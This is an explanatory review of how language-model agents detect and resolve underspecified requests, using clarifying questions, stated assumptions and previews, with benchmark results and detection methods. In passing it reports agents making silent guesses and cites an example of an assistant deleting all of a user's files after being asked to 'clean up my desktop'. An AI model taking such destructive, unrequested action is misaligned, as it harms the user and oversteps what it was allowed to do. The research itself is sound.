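# How language-model agents settle unclear requests with questions, plans and drafts

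## Incomplete requests and the ways an agent can respond

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, operates other software to carry out tasks. The user writes a request in ordinary language. The model chooses a tool (such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or an email account), fills in the tool's settings, reads the result and chooses again. At each turn of this loop, the model can call another tool, ask the user for clarification, or give its final response, as *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes.

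A chatbot can give a general answer to a vague request, but an agent has to turn the request into specific steps, and the request may not settle which ones. For example, a manager might ask an agent for a "quarterly report" without saying whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters. The two differ at the many companies whose financial year doesn't begin in January. If the year begins in October, the first fiscal quarter runs from October to December. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that spends 30 actions on the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, work it would have avoided by asking one question at the second step.

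A request like this is underspecified because the available context leaves open a choice on which the right outcome depends. The same words can be complete in another context. If the manager's message followed a long thread about the fiscal year, nothing would be missing. Every request leaves something open, but some of the open choices hardly affect the outcome. The manager did not choose a font either, and almost any font will do. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, calls such details underconstrained, meaning that any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. An agent should simply choose a reasonable option for these details.

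Researchers define "ambiguous" and "underspecified" differently. She and colleagues treat ambiguity as a property of the words alone, and underspecification as a property of the words together with their context. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) and *LHAW* (2026) use "ambiguous" only for requests with several readings, and "underspecified" only for requests that pose a clear problem but omit something needed to solve it. "Quarterly report" fits either description, and in both cases the agent has to choose one table. Gulati and colleagues adopt a more practical classification from *LHAW*, based on what is missing: the goal (what to deliver), the input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or the context (background knowledge of the field).

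### Three kinds of gap

What an agent should do about a gap depends on where the answer is.

The manager may know that the report needs fiscal quarters and have left it out, perhaps because everyone in the office takes it for granted. The agent can settle this in a few seconds by asking, and the answer is reliable because the manager already knows it. But people can't always put what they know into words. Ram and colleagues cite Gensors, a system that watches for conditions a user describes. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to state the criteria, so Gensors also accepts example images.

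The answer may instead be in the company's files. Last quarter's report is in the shared folder, with its columns labelled by fiscal quarter. Asking the manager would work, but it would give the manager work that the agent could have done. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks in simulated shopping, music and other everyday apps, formalizes this difference. It defines a task as four parts: the instruction, the starting state of the apps, a test of the outcome, and a set K of facts that only the user knows. When K is empty, the agent can finish the task without asking anything, however vague the instruction sounds.

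In the remaining case, nobody has the answer yet, so a set of stored facts cannot represent it. The manager may never have thought about which quarters the report should use, or may not have decided whether it is for the tax adviser or the sales team. Ram and colleagues call this kind of intent indeterminate: the user would accept some alternatives and reject others, but forms that preference only on seeing them. A requirement that the user forms or recognises only during the task is an emergent requirement. If asked about it directly, the manager may say "I don't know", or give an answer and retract it on seeing the table. Questions can still help the user work out an answer. Ram and colleagues distinguish these exploratory questions from diagnostic ones, which recover a settled answer. CASEbot, a program that helps users turn a vague health worry into a well-defined experiment on themselves,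 asks exploratory questions.

In records of real use, these cases are hard to tell apart. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, a deep research agent that searches the literature and writes long reports with citations. They selected conversations in which a researcher rewrote the request after reading an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45 percent lacked the scope (a period, place or population), 37 percent a technical term and 33 percent a preference about the answer; some lacked more than one. Because the sample includes only conversations with a rewrite, 176 in 203 is not the rate at which people leave things out in general. The comparison also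 doesn't distinguish what researchers forgot to say from what they learned later. A researcher who adds the correct technical term on the second try may have known it all along or picked it up from the agent's first report.

### Five ways to respond

An agent makes a silent assumption when it fills a gap in a request with a guess and does not tell the user. This is the easiest response, and it is also what happens when the agent doesn't notice the gap. The manager gets a tidy table in calendar quarters and discovers the error in front of the board, or never does. A guess can do more damage when the agent changes things instead of describing them. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Still, an agent that never guessed would be of little use. In *Our approach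 to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

The agent can make the same guess and say so: "I have used calendar quarters; tell me if you need fiscal ones." The manager can then spot a wrong guess, provided they read that sentence. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that the larger GPT and Claude models tend to state their assumptions, whereas Qwen's and Google's models more often leave them out. In their example, a traveller who relies on public transport books a room based on an itinerary that assumes a car.

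Stating an assumption does not make it more accurate. Wen and colleagues removed details from complete research questions and compared agents' answers to the incomplete and original versions. In three of four conditions, quality fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing the omission. The researchers suspect that agents mainly miss mild omissions, which are also easier to handle by guessing. If so, the comparison reflects how difficult the omissions were and is weak evidence about whether stating the assumption helped.

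Before it guesses or asks, the agent can look for the missing information in places such as last quarter's report or the accounting system's settings. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) collects failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed but did not check. When a user asks for fewer distractions while reading, agents rarely inspect the current settings, so they miss that the user has set up ambient sounds on purpose. But checking doesn't always settle the request. The old report shows what the company did last time, which is good evidence, but not a guarantee, of what the manager wants now.

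Looking can also uncover a gap that the request did not show. Chen and colleagues use the request "return the shirt I bought last week", which sounds complete until the agent opens the order history and finds several shirts. Further searching will not help at that point, so the agent should ask the user a clarifying question, meaning one intended to close a gap before or during the work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, note that coding agents already come with ways to ask, such as Claude Code's built-in question tool and the interactive modes in Codex and Cursor.

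Whether a question is worth asking depends on its value of information, which is how much the outcome is expected to improve if the agent learns the answer before acting. For the manager's report, this value is high if calendar and fiscal quarters give very different tables and the agent cannot tell which the manager is more likely to mean. It is zero if the firm's fiscal year begins in January, because the two kinds of quarter are then the same. An agent is over-asking when it asks a question whose answer is already in the files or would not justify the user's effort.

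Finally, the agent can show a preview, which is a plan, an example or a draft that the user can approve, correct or reject. Here it might be an empty table whose first column is headed "Q1 (January to March)". A manager who forgot to mention fiscal quarters would see the mistake, and one who had never considered the matter would have something to react to. A preview is therefore the natural response when the user has not yet formed a preference. It takes more work than a question, because the agent must make it and the user must study it, and a user who only skims it may approve the wrong heading.

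### The problem before agents

Researchers were weighing these options long before language models could use tools. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* addressed a dispute between designers who wanted software to act for people and designers who wanted to give people better controls. He proposed that the person and the program share the initiative. According to two of his twelve principles, a program should use dialogue to resolve its main uncertainties, while considering whether it might bother the user needlessly, and should do less but do it correctly when it is unsure.

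Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability *p* that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment without asking. The choice also depends on *b*, the gain from acting instead of staying idle when the user wants the service, and *c*, the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss from an unwanted appointment window is three times the gain from a wanted one, the program should act only when *p* is above 0.75. This threshold rises when the user is deep in other work and falls when the user is in a hurry.

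An agent can also ask before acting. A needless question usually annoys the user less than a needless action, but asking before a wanted action is usually a little worse than just acting. The agent therefore uses two thresholds instead of one for how likely the user is to want the action. It does nothing below the lower threshold, acts above the upper one and asks in between. LookOut also showed its guesses in a form the user could edit, an early kind of preview. When it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the likely week.

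LookOut's only uncertainty was whether the user wanted to schedule, so it never had to choose among questions. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied how to make that choice. They gathered 77,097 posts from three technical help forums, each with a reader's clarifying question and the original poster's answer. In their example, someone wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is a poor one because the answer is unlikely to matter. Asking whether the machine runs one exact build of the system is also poor, because a "no" would rule out only that build.

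Their model scores a question *q* about a post *p* by the expected usefulness of its answer:

EVPI(*q* | *p*) = Σ P(*a* | *p*, *q*) · U(*p* + *a*)

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. P is the probability of getting that answer, and U measures how much more complete adding it would make the post. The program found ten similar posts, took the questions asked there as candidates and the authors' replies as possible answers, and used neural networks to estimate P and U. The formula leaves out the drawbacks of asking, so it can rank questions but cannot be used to decide when not to ask. Rao and Daumé also had pairs of experts judge the candidates for 500 posts. Most posts had several good questions. The two experts seldom agreed on the single best one (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other (0.87).

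In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions that people had typed into Google, rather than asking users what they meant. Over half the questions had more than one answer. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" could refer to the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the cinema release on 16 November. Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after someone had read a page or more. This is hard to reconcile with the remark in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request.

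Min and colleagues asked systems to give every answer to an ambiguous question, each with a reworded question that it fits. When the answers are dates, listing them all is quick and complete. An agent could similarly make both tables for the manager, though this would double the work, but it cannot return both shirts when the user wants to return only one. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) returned to asking the user, and paired each of 5,653 of these ambiguous questions with a clarifying question that would identify the reading the user meant.

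### How experiments score an agent's questions

Testing an agent's questions requires someone to answer them repeatedly and consistently, so researchers often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and holds the withheld information. Chen and colleagues start from a complete task, such as returning the Nike shirt bought on January 15. They shorten the instruction to "the shirt I bought last week", make sure the order history contains several shirts, and give the simulated user the missing detail as a question-and-answer pair. When the agent asks something, the simulated user first checks whether the question matches a stored one. If it does, the simulated user gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. Trinh and colleagues use a stricter simulated human that returns either the stored answer or the words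 "irrelevant question".

A simulated user of this kind has settled preferences from the start, so it can represent the manager who forgot to mention fiscal quarters. A manager who has yet to decide has to be simulated with a model whose preferences form during the interaction.

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of real gaps that the questions cover. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a task with five gaps and an agent that asks 50 questions. If four questions each hit a different gap and the other 46 miss, recall is 80 percent and precision is 8 percent. To stop agents from scoring well by asking about everything, they combine the two in a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 14.5 percent in this example. They also used recall to check that the gaps in their tasks emerge only during the work.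 On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a recall of 61 percent when it could explore the database and 11 percent when it had only the task description.

Many experiments score finished work by pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. This measure is generous, especially to agents that guess, since a real user normally wants the first attempt to be right. An agent that chose at random between fiscal and calendar quarters on every attempt would be right at least once in three with a probability of 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 percent. Trinh and colleagues guard against this by including only gaps with too many possible answers to guess, and by dropping any task that models pass more than 5 percent of the time without asking. Wan, Xu and Zhao (2026) instead check whether the agent obtained the information behind its result in *EA-Bench*, a test built on office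 work. When they left out, muddled or padded the instructions of the easier tasks, 22.7 percent of the successful results rested on assumptions that the agent had not confirmed.

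## Methods for detecting that a request is incomplete

Before an agent can ask whether "quarterly report" means fiscal or calendar quarters, it has to notice that the request leaves the choice open. Researchers have built several methods that explicitly flag such gaps, but whether a gap merits a question is a separate decision.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest detector is an extra prompt containing the request, its context and an instruction to check whether anything is missing. The model returns a yes or no, or a question for the user.

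Developers can also get a graded score by asking the model directly whether a request needs clarification. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) added the line "Is a follow-up question needed here?" after each request and used the probability of the reply "No" as the score. They tested this with GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 models on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A useful score should rank requests that clarification would improve above requests that it would not. Given one request of each kind, guessing ranks them correctly 50 percent of the time. Across six combinations of model and task, this score ranked them correctly between 37 and 55 percent of the time.

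A recent coding model, GPT-5.5, is fairly accurate when it asks questions, but it seldom asks. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of 419 underspecified and 80 complete programming tasks with a list of the questions each task calls for. Agents could ask up to five questions per task. Under a plain instruction to ask or write code, GPT-5.5 reached a precision of 59 percent and a recall of 15 percent. Fang and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, which may have lowered the recall.

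Asking a model directly whether a request is incomplete has a weakness, because the model checking for the gap is the same one that would overlook it. If it reads "quarter" as "calendar quarter" without considering another meaning, it will probably report that nothing is missing.

### Measuring disagreement between attempts

Running the model several times can expose a choice that it doesn't mention. Suppose a developer has the agent interpret the manager's request ten times, with some randomness in each attempt, and sorts the results by the kind of quarter assumed. If *pᵢ* is the share of attempts in group *i*, the disagreement can be expressed as an entropy:

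H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If seven attempts assume fiscal quarters and three assume calendar quarters, the entropy is H = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. If all ten attempts assume fiscal quarters, H is 0 even if the manager wants calendar quarters, because entropy measures only how much the attempts differ from one another. Similarly, the 70 percent share in the first example is how often the model assumes fiscal quarters, not the probability that the manager wants them.

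*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to programming, where a computer can check for disagreement by running the code. A model first writes some test inputs, and the system varies them automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The system then samples several programs for the same request and runs them all on these inputs. If every output matches, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If any output differs, it groups the programs by behaviour and shows the model one from each group. The model then works out how they differ and writes questions for the user. For "write a function to sort a list of elements", some programs sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the system asks which order the user wants.

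The check flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems. Ten people answered the resulting questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71 to 81 percent. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, reached 74 percent. But the participants saw the tests that the finished program had to pass, including the expected outputs, so their answers were probably more exact than those of a real user clarifying their own request.

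The check needs programs that return comparable outputs. Mu and colleagues note that it does not suit code that takes images or files as input or returns no value. It also raises false alarms, because one faulty program among several correct ones is enough to make a clear request look ambiguous.

Zhang and Choi's own method, INTENT-SIM, compares simulated user answers instead of finished solutions. The model writes one clarifying question, then answers it ten times, playing the user. A second, smaller model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is the score. For a translation of "There, on the trunk", the model asked what type of trunk the user meant. Six of the ten answers described the back of a car and four a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston "has", eight answers referred to awards won and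 two to nominations, which gives 0.72 bits.

INTENT-SIM ranked requests better than the alternatives in four of the six combinations, but its ranking scores ranged only from 50 to 63 percent. When Zhang and Choi used it to pick a tenth of the requests for clarification, it captured between 6 and 24 percent of the improvement available from clarifying everything, compared with 10 percent for a random tenth. Ten samples can be split between two groups in only six ways, so many requests get the same score. And because the method simulates answers to a single question, it can't detect a gap that the question doesn't address.

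Comparing different models might catch some guesses that one model makes every time. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous requirements lead to divergent programs, both from the same model and across different models, and advises developers to clarify the requirements when the divergence is large. But models that learned from similar text may make the same guess, and comparing them won't reveal it.

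### Uncertainty about intent and uncertainty about the task

Ten attempts at the manager's report could give different totals because the agent is unsure which quarters the manager wants, or because it is unsure how to combine two database tables without counting some sales twice. The manager can quickly say which quarters to include, but a question about the tables would waste the manager's time and probably not fix the error. The agent can't determine which problem it has from a detector that reports only "uncertain".

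In Zhang and Choi's translation test, clarification helped one model but not another that lacked the skill to use it. Each English sentence had two possible French translations, so a model without context could do no better than 50 percent. Given a clarifying question and its answer, GPT-3 favoured the right translation 86 percent of the time. LLaMA-2 7B, given the same help, scored 47 percent, which Zhang and Choi attribute to its poor command of languages other than English. A request is therefore worth flagging when it is open to several readings and the model could handle it once told which one is meant.

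INTENT-SIM tries to isolate these requests by varying only what the user might answer. This made little difference on question answering with GPT-3, where INTENT-SIM scored 62.8 percent and a rival method scored 62.5 percent. The rival method measures disagreement among the model's final outputs, so it mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

Fang and colleagues separate the two more directly by testing one question at a time. CONTRA has a model propose many questions about a programming request, each with two plausible answers. It drops questions that are unrelated to the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs under one answer and three under the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree on it, so a single bug can't trigger a question.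 CONTRA keeps the question if the two groups give different agreed outputs on at least one input. With GPT-5-mini, removing this check lowered precision from 36 to 28 percent and raised recall from 35 to 39 percent, so the check also discards some questions that were worth asking.

For agents that use tools, Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, attach uncertainty to each tool's settings and their possible values. They distinguish what the user has left unspecified from what the model is unsure of predicting. If the manager's reporting tool has a setting for the type of quarter, an agent could then identify that the request doesn't specify the type.

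### Reporting two scores at every step

An agent may take dozens of steps, and drawing ten samples at each of 30 steps takes 300 calls to the model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) instead has the agent write down two numbers at each step as part of its normal output. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal fixes every detail, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's estimate, from 0 to 1, that its next action will bring the task closer to completion.

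The agent first reasons about the situation, then scores and explains its request uncertainty, and only then chooses an action and rates its confidence in it. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. Both scores and their explanations stay in the agent's history for use in later steps. Because the two scores are separate, an agent choosing among 40 nearly identical shirts can report low confidence in its choice without suggesting that the user left something out.

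Matsnev tested this on two sets of simulated tasks and deliberately made half of the tasks incomplete. In the shopping set, he removed details such as colour and material, leaving only the product type and price limit. In the household set, he removed either the object or its destination, leaving goals like "put a mug somewhere". Five models, including GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.7, attempted 100 tasks per setting. If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full goal and carried on. The two comparison methods use a single confidence score per step, which ReAct+UE discards after each step and Uncertainty-Aware Memory keeps in the history.

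Matsnev calculated precision and recall per task, based on whether the agent asked about the incomplete ones. Their harmonic mean, F1, averaged 0.68 on the household tasks, compared with 0.39 for ReAct+UE and 0.50 for Uncertainty-Aware Memory. On the shopping tasks, it averaged 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21 for the same two methods.

These gains look less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks. Because half the tasks were incomplete, that agent would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The two-score method still has higher accuracy on the household tasks, where it sorted 68 percent correctly and always asking would sort 50 percent. On the shopping tasks it sorted 49 percent correctly, no better than chance. Results on the shopping tasks varied widely by model. GLM-4.7 asked on 83 percent of the incomplete tasks with a precision of 69 percent, whereas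 GPT-5.1 asked on 11 percent of them, and most of its questions were about complete tasks.

The extra reporting may also distract the agent. Averaged over Matsnev's five test sets, agents completed 28.6 percent of tasks with ReAct+UE and 27.0 percent with two scores. The difference could be due to chance, but Matsnev found that in some failed attempts agents debated at length whether the goal was complete and then gave little thought to the action. He also found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident under every method and on every test set, so a reported confidence of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of success. Matsnev made the requests incomplete by deleting words, so the results may not carry over to requests that people leave incomplete on their own.

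### Tracing an action back to its evidence

A detector can also examine what the agent is about to do. ProvenanceGuard, a program built by She and colleagues, pauses any action that would change something, such as sending an email or editing a file, and looks for evidence supporting it in the user's words, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps. To limit interruptions, it lets the agent read and search freely.

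Suppose a manager writes "send the board the first-quarter report", and the agent proposes to email the board a report with the period set to January to March. ProvenanceGuard first checks the tool, using a model to judge whether emailing a report serves the step that the agent says it is working on. It then checks that the recipient and the period each have a source in the context, although the match need not be literal. For example, it accepts a payment of $1,700 if the user mentioned owing two months' rent at $850 a month. Text that the agent is meant to compose, such as the body of the email, is exempt.

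January to March might pass this check, since it is a common meaning of "first quarter". The last check is designed for such cases. It gives a model the context but not the proposed action, and the model judges whether the context supports more than one course of action. Hiding the proposed action keeps the model from simply justifying it. If the context supports October to December equally well, ProvenanceGuard blocks the email, and the agent can ask the manager.

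She and colleagues tested it on records of agents at work. They took cases from Agent-SafetyBench in which agents tend to act without necessary information, had GPT-5 attempt them, and labelled the results by hand. Of these records, 148 contained an unjustified action and 34 did not. They also took 62 records with wrong actions and 326 successful ones from WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks. Each of eleven models served as the checker. The baseline was a single prompt that defined each kind of error and asked the same model for a verdict.

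| Average over 11 models | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified actions missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong actions missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Justified records interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful records interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The Agent-SafetyBench results are the most relevant to incomplete requests because most of the errors there come from missing information. The rise in needless interruptions was not statistically significant, but 34 records are too few to rule out a real increase. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard did not help the strongest checkers detect more wrong actions. GPT-5 missed 2 percent of wrong actions with the single prompt and 7 percent with ProvenanceGuard, but it interrupted 45 percent of the successful records with the single prompt and only 13 percent with ProvenanceGuard.

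She and colleagues also tested a single prompt that demands evidence, without separate stages. This version missed 14.7 percent of the unjustified actions on Agent-SafetyBench, so much of the improvement comes from making the model look for evidence at all. But it interrupted 37 percent of the successful WorkBench records, more than either alternative. The separate stages average 3.6 model calls per case and raise the cost from about 0.3 to 1.1 cents.

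The method depends on the agent's own account of its plan. If the agent has misunderstood the whole task, each action may fit the plan and still be wrong. In these tests GPT-5 reconstructed the plans afterwards, because the records didn't include them. The rule about alternatives also ignores how much the choice matters. As written, it would block an action whenever the context supports a second option, even if the user would be equally happy with either.

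### Giving detection to a separate agent

An agent busy with a task may lose track of whether it understood the request. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divides the work between two agents. The main agent reads and edits code, while an intent agent follows the record of that work and looks for missing information. When the intent agent finds a gap, the system asks the user a question.

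They tested the arrangement on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that a correct repair must pass. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4 percent of the tasks, while a single agent that could also ask questions resolved 61.2 percent. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study's June revision, adds that an agent that could not ask resolved 54.8 percent and one with the complete problem description resolved 70.4 percent. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the performance lost to the missing details. With Kimi K2.6, the pair also resolved 69.4 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for the single agent.

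According to the same summary, the Claude pair asked questions on 69 percent of tasks, about three each time, while the Kimi pair asked on 87 percent, nearly nine each time. The Claude pair resolved 77 percent of the tasks on which it asked nothing, almost exactly the rate of the agent that couldn't ask. This suggests that the Claude pair mostly refrained from asking when it didn't need to.

Fang and colleagues compared this approach with others on ClarifyCodeBench and found a much smaller advantage, averaged over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

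| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Separate intent agent | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Edwards and Schuster counted repaired programs, and an agent can repair a program without finding every gap. Fang and colleagues counted questions that matched a prepared list, so a sensible question missing from the list counted as a mistake. They also designed CONTRA, the method that performed best.

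CONTRA's intermediate results help explain why recall stays low. When CONTRA prompted the models repeatedly for possible questions, they produced most of the listed ones within about four rounds, along with many useless ones. After filtering, half of the listed questions remained, but only 22 percent of the remaining candidates matched the list. Choosing at most five to ask raised precision to 45 percent and cut recall to 38 percent. On these programming tasks, the models could usually generate the right question but had more trouble telling it apart from the others.

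## How often agents miss what they have not been told

Most agents have no separate component for detecting missing information, so whether they ask the user a question depends on the model's own tendency to ask. Researchers measure this tendency by withholding a detail that the task needs and checking whether the agent asks for it. Scores on these tests rose steeply between 2025 and late 2026. It is less clear how much of this improvement ordinary users see, because many of the tests instruct the agent to ask questions, and users usually don't.

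### First results, from 2025

In 2025 most chat assistants answered incomplete questions without asking anything. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 messages that each left out crucial information, and used another model to grade every first reply out of 10. For example, a reply lost 4 points if its questions missed the most important unknown. The models averaged 24 percent of the available points. Twelve of the older ones scored below 10 percent and almost never asked questions, while the newest (Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and two versions of GPT-5) scored between 62 and 81 percent.

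The habit of asking questions could be fragile. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 percent, but nearly any addition to the message lowered its score, even a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. The grading treats a question as the better reply, though Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their message is vague and prefer an immediate best guess.

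Coding agents asked even less often. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail. Agents then worked with the full report, with the shortened report alone, or with the shortened report and a simulated user who had the full one. In the last case, the instructions required agents to ask questions. Without that requirement, agents almost never asked, even about the shortened reports.

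When they had to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more problems than they did from the shortened report alone. The largest relative gain was 74 percent, which would take an agent from 23 solved problems in 100 to 40. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the performance it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent. Some of the gain came because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a real user might not know. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13 percent of the problems where it got this information and under 5 percent of the rest.

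A separate experiment tested whether agents could tell when to ask. Each agent received either the full or the shortened report at random, with one of three increasingly strong instructions: that it could ask if anything was unclear, that it should check that it had all the necessary information, or that asking was critical to success. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete from incomplete reports with 89 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 84 percent.

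Those two figures are each model's best result, Sonnet 4's with the strongest instruction and Sonnet 3.5's with the middle one. With the mildest instruction, Sonnet 4 asked about 56 percent of the shortened reports and Sonnet 3.5 about 19 percent. Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. The strongest led Sonnet 3.5 to ask needlessly about 36 percent of the full reports, and Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every report, full or shortened. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction, so it was right half the time.

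The gaps in this test were unusually large. Real reports that lack information still tend to include more code, error messages and other concrete details than GPT-4o's short versions did, so a model that missed these gaps would probably miss subtler ones. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions from the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code first and asked on its tenth turn would have counted as not asking.

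### Gaps that appear during the work

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench around gaps that an agent finds only after it has started. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, published in April 2026, they had specialists plant 1,131 gaps in 300 tasks, half of them database questions and half software problems. In 42 percent of the gaps, a necessary value is missing. One database question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36 percent are ambiguous, for example about which countries count as the Middle East. The remaining 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern ones.

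Each task has three to five gaps, and an agent can pass only by closing all of them. When Elfeki and colleagues removed access to the database, Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps scores 14.5 percent. An ordinary average would give it 44 percent, which would let an agent raise its score by asking about everything.

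In April 2026, the models did well when they had all the facts and badly when they had to ask for them. The table gives their pass@3 scores.

| Model, April 2026 | Database, all facts given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
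| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |

These numbers are lower than the agents' recall because an agent must close every gap in a task to succeed. Opus 4.6 found 62 percent of the gaps in the main run of the database tasks, which average four gaps each. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in 0.62⁴, or 15 percent, of attempts, and would have a 38 percent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Real gaps and attempts are not independent, so the exact match with the table is partly luck, but the calculation shows how an agent can notice most gaps and still fail most tasks.

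Recall was lower on the software tasks, where no model found more than 38 percent of the gaps. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common engineering practice that they can always fill a gap with a plausible default. Models have fewer defaults for a database question about a company's own definitions, which makes the gap easier to recognise.

These scores are now out of date. In the public ranking that Trinh and colleagues maintain, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first on 5 December 2026 with 79.67, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 77.33. Both scores have a margin of error of a little over 4 points, so their order is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra had 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.00.

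The ranking doesn't label its score column, and the text beside it describes both Ask-F1 and pass@3. The scores are probably pass@3. A score of 79.67 matches 239 tasks out of 300, and most of the other scores also match a whole number of tasks out of 300, which would be unlikely for Ask-F1. The margins of error are also the size expected for a proportion of 300 tasks.

Some older models' scores in the December ranking don't match the accompanying text, which dates from an earlier stage. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 in the ranking but solved 24 percent of all tasks according to the text. The higher figure can't be its database score alone, since 38.33 percent of 150 tasks is not a whole number. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rose, from about 20 to 35.33, but GPT-5.3 Codex stayed at about 4. Trinh and colleagues most likely reran some of the models under different conditions, though they don't say so.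 The safest comparison is therefore within the December ranking, where the leaders solve about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

This large, rapid improvement doesn't show that the new models ask without being told to, because the instructions tell every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find the information itself. A ranking by solved tasks also doesn't account for wasted questions, so an agent that asked 50 questions per task could come first. Some of the rise may also come from practice on similar problems, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public and reinforcement learning on HiL-Bench tasks raises scores.

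Every gap planted in HiL-Bench matters and can't be filled by guessing, whereas many gaps in real requests are harmless. A HiL-Bench score therefore measures how an agent handles serious gaps, but it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary request leads to a wrong result.

### Search and research agents

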